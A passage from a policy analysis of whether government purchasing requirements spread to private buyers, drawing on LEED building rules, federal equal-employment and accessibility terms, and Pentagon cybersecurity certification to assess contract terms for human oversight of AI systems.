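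| Next to a city with a rule | 0.15 more per year (12%) | 0.7 more per year (10%) |

Each year under a rule also added about 0.56 registrations of the city's own buildings. Private developers therefore registered almost four extra buildings for every extra public one. The results for neighboring cities are useful because favorable treatment by a city's permit office cannot explain them.

### Why private developers followed

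Simcoe and Toffel think the rules solved a coordination problem. Developers were reluctant to plan green buildings until local architects and contractors knew how to build them, and architects and contractors were reluctant to learn until developers wanted such buildings. A city's promise to build to the LEED standard gave architects and contractors a reason to take the LEED exam, and private developers could then hire them.

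They tested this against two simpler explanations. If the rules had mainly made people aware of LEED, the effect should have been larger in cities with more environmentally minded or better-educated residents, who would have been more likely to act on the information, but it was not. If the rules had mainly lowered prices by giving established suppliers more business, the effect should have been larger in small cities, where suppliers had less competition and less work. Instead, it was about the same in small and big cities, or somewhat larger in big ones.

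Simcoe and Toffel then checked whether developers and professionals influenced each other. To isolate the influence of professionals, they used the number of green policies in cities 25 to 50 miles away. An architect might work that far away, but they assumed that a distant city's policy would not otherwise affect a local developer. They found that more accredited professionals nearby led to more private registrations. In the other direction, each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city. The chicken-and-egg explanation requires both effects, but finding them does not prove it.

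### Limits of the California evidence

Matching removes only the differences that researchers can measure. Simcoe and Toffel also ran a stricter test, comparing the same cities before and after a rule. Cities with a rule still showed an increase, but it was no longer statistically significant. Only the results for neighboring cities remained significant, and professionals there had begun seeking accreditation at a faster rate before the rule took effect. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public debate about the coming rule had alerted these professionals. That is plausible, but another local trend could have caused both the rule and the faster accreditation.

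The study also counts registrations, which declare an intention to seek a certificate. Few registered projects seem to drop out, but the study doesn't measure how much energy the buildings saved. A label for well-supervised AI would have the same problem, since private companies might adopt it without catching more of the software's errors.

Conditions in California also favored private adoption of LEED. Public bodies accounted for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, so builders had good reason to follow their preferences. Private owners also benefited, because LEED buildings rented for 3% to 5% more than comparable ones. And LEED was just emerging as the main standard, so government demand could still influence its adoption. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results where government buys little, private buyers gain little or the standard is already mature.

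For human oversight of AI, the equivalent of an accredited professional would be an outside evaluator who can test whether reviewers catch the software's errors. Hospitals can't easily order such tests because few firms offer them, and few firms will offer them without customers. An agency could create that demand by requiring outside tests in its contracts, although it would also give an advantage to whichever method it chose. Simcoe and Toffel raise the same concern about LEED and note that companies sometimes design voluntary standards to prevent stricter regulation.

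### Equal-employment duties on federal contractors

President Lyndon Johnson signed Executive Order 11246 in September 1965. According to the National Partnership for Women & Families, an advocacy group, the order prohibited federal contractors from discriminating on grounds including race and required them to find and remove barriers to equal opportunity. Larger contractors also had to set goals and timetables for hiring minorities (Carmody, 2017, *Affirmative Action, On and Off*), but the order did not require quotas.

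The employment order affected private business directly because it covered a contractor's whole workforce, including people who never worked on a federal contract. Covered firms came to employ about a fifth of American workers. The interesting question about spillover is therefore what firms did once they had no federal contract. GSA's AI clause is much narrower, covering only the product the government buys.

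*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller 2017) draws on differences in when workplaces came under the order and when they left it. Five years after a workplace first came under the order, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing at a similar pace after the order stopped applying to the workplace.

Miller argues that the order led employers to improve how they screen applicants, and that they kept the better methods. The American Economic Association (2017) gives the example of a firm that hired through employees' friends and relatives, who tend to be of the same race as them, and then set up a human resources department that recruits more widely. The firm has already paid to set up the department, so it has little reason to close it when a contract ends. But the association cautions that researchers can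 see little of how companies hire, so nobody can be sure that screening explains the result.

*Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022), a US Census Bureau working paper, applies a method based on Miller's to more recent records, from 2000 to 2014, and reaches a different result. It finds that winning a federal contract had no effect on employment shares or hiring for any minority group.

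Both findings could be correct for their periods. Minority employment at contractors grew fastest in the 1970s and early 1980s, then more slowly. By 2000, most large employers probably had professional recruiters whether or not they sold to the government, so the order had less left to change. Weaker enforcement could also explain the slowdown. In either case, a purchasing rule that changes private firms in its first decades may have no further effect later.

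President Trump revoked the order on January 21, 2025, and gave contractors 90 days to stop following it. He also told agencies to make contractors certify that they run no diversity programs that violate anti-discrimination law. Different presidents had used contracts to make firms widen their recruitment and later to make them reconsider their diversity programs, without a vote in Congress on either change. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 still prohibited discrimination by most employers.

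Miller's result doesn't predict what contractors will do after the revocation. The firms he studied left regulation at different times while the order remained in force, and some may have expected to bid for federal work again. In 2025 every contractor was released at once, and keeping some of the programs became a legal risk. If contractors' hiring practices are much the same in several years, that will be stronger evidence of persistence than Miller had.

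### Accessible software and the vendor report

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which Congress strengthened in 1998, requires federal agencies to buy and use technology that is accessible to people with disabilities. A blind caseworker, for example, must be able to operate the agency's claims software with a screen reader. Agencies are responsible for meeting the technical standards, so they need each vendor to tell them which standards its product meets.

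Vendors usually report this on a form called the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT). Their trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council, created and maintains the form. A vendor tests its product against the standards and records the result for each one. According to Microassist, a company that sells accessibility services, almost all federal solicitations require the form. State and local governments, nonprofits and some private purchasing departments have also adopted it.

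Other buyers copied the government's terms in this case because reusing them saves work for both sides. A vendor that has completed the accessibility form for a federal agency can send the same file to a bank, and the bank can ask for it without hiring an accessibility expert to write questions.

However, federal purchasing may not be the main reason private buyers ask for the form. Microassist also points to other disability laws, some of which bind private businesses, and to employers' wish to create an inclusive workplace. A hotel chain that requests the form may want to avoid a lawsuit. Microassist doesn't count the private buyers that use the form, and it has a commercial interest in describing its use as widespread.

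A vendor can also submit a complete report stating that its software fails several accessibility standards, and the buyer may purchase it anyway. Federal guidance suggests that agencies ask for a demonstration in addition to the report when a vendor will modify an ordinary product for them.

The VPAT has the same weakness as the AI fact sheets that American cities use, which is that vendors assess their own products. But every vendor answers against the same published technical standards, so a buyer can compare two products line by line, and an expert can repeat a test to check an answer. The cities' question about whether a human can override an AI system isn't tied to any such standard, so one vendor might answer yes because a supervisor can edit a database and another because every screen has an override button. A federal standard for oversight features would make the answers easier to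 compare and probably easier for private buyers to reuse.

### Defense cybersecurity terms

The Pentagon has had trouble enforcing cybersecurity terms on its own contractors, let alone spreading them to other companies. Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information must follow a security standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The standard had been in place for eight years when the Pentagon began to phase in certification in November 2025, according to GovEvents' *Tracking the Rollout of CMMC*. Until then, contractors generally assessed their own compliance.

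The results were poor enough that the Pentagon established a new system, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), in 2019. That year, the Pentagon's inspector general audited a group of contractors and found that they did not consistently use required protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in.

CMMC kept the existing security requirements and required companies to show that they met them. At Level 1, a company certifies that it follows 15 basic controls. At Level 2, companies with more sensitive information must follow 110 controls. The program's second phase, which was due to start on November 10, 2026, would require many of these Level 2 companies to have an assessment by an outside organisation.

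On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended that phase. It kept self-assessments but dropped the plan to require outside certification in November (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Contractors still have to protect the information and meet their other cybersecurity duties, as the law firm Steptoe (2026) notes, but for now many of them do not need an outsider to confirm that they follow the controls.

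Officials feared that the requirement would drive many businesses out of defense work. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate that compliance would cost small businesses more than $7 billion. Businesses that had already adopted the 110 controls would have paid mainly for the assessor and the paperwork, so the officials' fear suggests that many had not adopted them. Even so, the assessor's fee and paperwork alone could be too much for a small machine shop.

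In September, the Pentagon was still working through contractors' comments on reforming its CMMC program (Harper, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026). By late October, the task force reviewing the program had outlined short-term and medium-term steps to address its problems (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026).

The suspension also illustrates a risk to markets for outside evaluators. Professionals in California invested in LEED because they could rely on cities to need them. But cybersecurity assessors who hired staff for November 2026 lost demand the Pentagon had promised, and will probably be more cautious next time. If an agency announces outside tests of AI oversight and then withdraws the requirement, evaluators could be harder to find than if it had never announced the tests.

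AI contracts already resemble defense contracts from the years of self-assessment, since agencies report on their own safeguards and vendors describe their own products. The defense experience suggests that some of these reports will be wrong, that agencies may not learn how many until they pay someone to check, and that small vendors will object to the cost of testing. An agency could reduce that cost for vendors by paying for the tests itself or by testing only systems that affect important decisions.

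### When a vendor sells one version to everyone

A simple model helps explain why some of these requirements spread more easily than others. Suppose a government requires a feature that private customers have not asked for. The vendor can build it into the product for everyone, or keep a separate version for government. It will sell one version if:

cost of keeping two versions > extra cost per unit × private sales

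In this illustration, which uses invented figures, a company sells software that ranks claims to both a benefits agency and private insurers that handle 10 million claims a year. Maintaining a second version would take three engineers, at a total cost of $600,000 a year.

The agency first requires an audit log, which costs one cent per claim to store. It then requires a person to spend 12 minutes reviewing each recommendation, which costs $8 per claim at $40 an hour. For comparison, assume that the vendor would have to supply these reviewers.

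| | Audit log | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost per private claim | $0.01 | $8 |
| Private claims per year | 10 million | 10 million |
| Yearly cost of including it for private customers | $100,000 | $80 million |
| Yearly cost of keeping two versions | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Cheaper choice | One version for everyone | Two versions |

Every customer gets the log because a separate version would cost six times as much as the storage. Storage would remain cheaper until the insurers handled more than 60 million claims a year. Private customers would get the human review only if they handled fewer than 75,000 claims a year. Cutting each review to 72 seconds would reduce the total cost to $8 million, still more than 13 times the cost of a separate version.

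The assumption about who supplies the reviewers makes spillover look easier than it is. The customer normally employs them, so the vendor can sell the same software to an agency with 100 caseworkers and to an insurer with none. Because the vendor doesn't need a second version, the left side of the inequality falls to about zero, and the requirement doesn't spread to the insurer.

Even the log may not spread as easily as the table suggests. The vendor could write one program with a setting that switches the log off. If testing both settings costs only $20,000 a year, switching the log off for insurers is cheaper than paying $100,000 for storage. Insurers would still benefit, because any of them could ask for the log and get it quickly, though the vendor might charge extra for it.

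The model also depends on the vendor wanting the government's business. The vendor will stop selling to the agency if the contract brings in less profit than the cheaper way of complying costs. In the example, the log is worth supplying if the contract brings in more than $100,000 a year in profit.

Accessible software fits the model well. Once a vendor has made its program work with a screen reader, giving the improvement to another customer costs almost nothing, and removing it would take work. The cybersecurity controls are different because much of their cost rises with the number of employees and computers. A manufacturer can put its defense work on a separate, protected network and leave its other systems as they are. Johnson's employment order prevented firms from making a similar split because it covered their whole workforce.

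The model doesn't explain the spread of LEED, since every building is a separate product. Private developers adopted LEED after cities did because the supply of specialists had grown. A requirement too expensive to include in every product might therefore still spread if it creates a profession of specialists whom private customers can hire.

### Why features may spread and staffing may not

Most of the oversight features that a contract can require are like the audit log in that a vendor has to develop them only once and can then copy them for every customer at little cost. Examples include a display of reasons, an override, a link to the original medical record and a tool for planting test errors.

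An insurer has to pay for the human work again with each claim. A private insurer could receive all of these features and still let one employee approve 3,000 recommendations a day. It could leave the tool for planting errors unused and set the cap on daily recommendations as high as it liked. The features would spread, but they would be much less effective than they were in an agency with enough caseworkers.

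Miller's finding suggests an exception for duties that fall on the vendor's own organisation. For example, GSA's clause requires vendors to give notice of weaker guardrails, and a vendor needs staff who track changes to the model to do this. Those staff can also notify private customers with little extra work, and the vendor might keep them after its federal contract ends. It is more likely to keep them if they also help it fix its own product, just as better recruitment may have helped the employers in Miller's study.

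Private customers may also have their own reasons to want records. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its filing that it remains unclear when an AI agent's actions could legally bind the organisation using it. A company whose agent has ordered the wrong goods will want to know what the agent did and who approved it. Anthropic also warned that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace. A customer that reads both warnings may well pay for records but decide that enough reviewers would cost too much.

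### Government's share of the AI market

Government is a much smaller customer for the largest AI companies than it was for Californian builders. Anthropic provides the best figures because it has filed to sell shares to the public. It had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Franzen. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports another $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which brings the nine-month total to about $33.1 billion.

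Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon agreement, spread evenly over its two years, would have brought in at most about $75 million in those nine months, or 0.2% of the company's revenue. In a court declaration reported in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, projected that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone were at risk. Even $900 million would be less than 3% of the company's revenue for the nine months.

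These are rough estimates of what Anthropic stood to lose, and its actual government revenue was probably lower because the Pentagon excluded it in March. They also leave out civilian agencies. But the investor research site Sacra reports that no single customer accounted for more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. The government's total share could still be higher than 10%, because agencies may be counted as several customers or may buy the model through a cloud company or contractor that resells it.

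Anthropic may not be typical, because its business sales have grown unusually fast and its relations with the government have been unusually bad. Comparable figures for other leading vendors are scarce. OpenAI has sold to agencies at nominal prices. Microsoft and Google also sell office software and cloud services, so it is hard to tell which of their government sales count as AI.

With a share of a few percent, the government has little power to impose expensive terms on these companies. The leading developers could give up federal sales without much effect on their income, as Anthropic was prepared to do. Quartz reports that the number of Anthropic's clients spending at least $1 million a year more than doubled after February, when the Pentagon dispute became public.

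The government can do more damage by discouraging a vendor's other customers than by withdrawing its own business. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars across its whole business, several times the value of its Pentagon work. Its prospectus still lists lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation among the possible effects of government actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But this power comes from exclusion and publicity, and is poorly suited to getting a vendor to add an override button.

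Governments need much less bargaining power to secure terms that cost vendors little. A company with billions in private revenue may still add a log for a small federal contract if the log costs little and the contract could lead to larger ones. Under the model, vendors of specialised software also appear to be better targets than the largest developers. A firm that earns a third of its income from public agencies and the rest from insurers can't easily give up its government contracts, and it may be too small to maintain separate versions of its product for the two groups. A firm that sells only to governments would accept almost any term, but it has no private customers who would also receive the changed product.

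Conditions for AI therefore only partly match those in California. Methods for testing human oversight are as unsettled as green building standards were when LEED began, so an early requirement could help establish one method. Private customers would benefit from records, but nobody has shown that supervised AI earns them more money, whereas LEED offices earned higher rents. The government's share of the largest vendors' sales is also far below the 26% in Simcoe and Toffel's example.

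### Direct evidence from AI contracts

No direct evidence so far shows that an AI purchasing rule has changed private contracts. No published study has measured such a change, and no vendor is known to have rewritten its terms for private customers because of OMB's memoranda, GSA's clause, Canada's directive or the European model clauses. The lawyers who say companies are borrowing government purchasing terms don't identify any private contracts that contain them.

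It is too early to expect any evidence for the GSA clause, but the other rules have had more time. Private contracts are usually confidential, so some spillover could have happened without researchers noticing.

Researchers could examine products instead of contracts, recording whether software has an audit log or an override switched on for ordinary commercial customers before and after its vendor accepts GSA's clause. Similar software from vendors that don't sell to the government would be the comparison group, much as the 180 cities without a rule were in California. The GovAI Coalition's member cities could provide another test if they adopt its vendor agreement at different times.

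Such a study would need a public record that covers both groups of vendors. Simcoe and Toffel had the Green Building Council's database, which listed both private and public projects. The existing AI registers mostly list what governments use, and vendors' fact sheets rarely specify which features private customers receive. Adding a question about those features to the fact sheets would be an easy first step.
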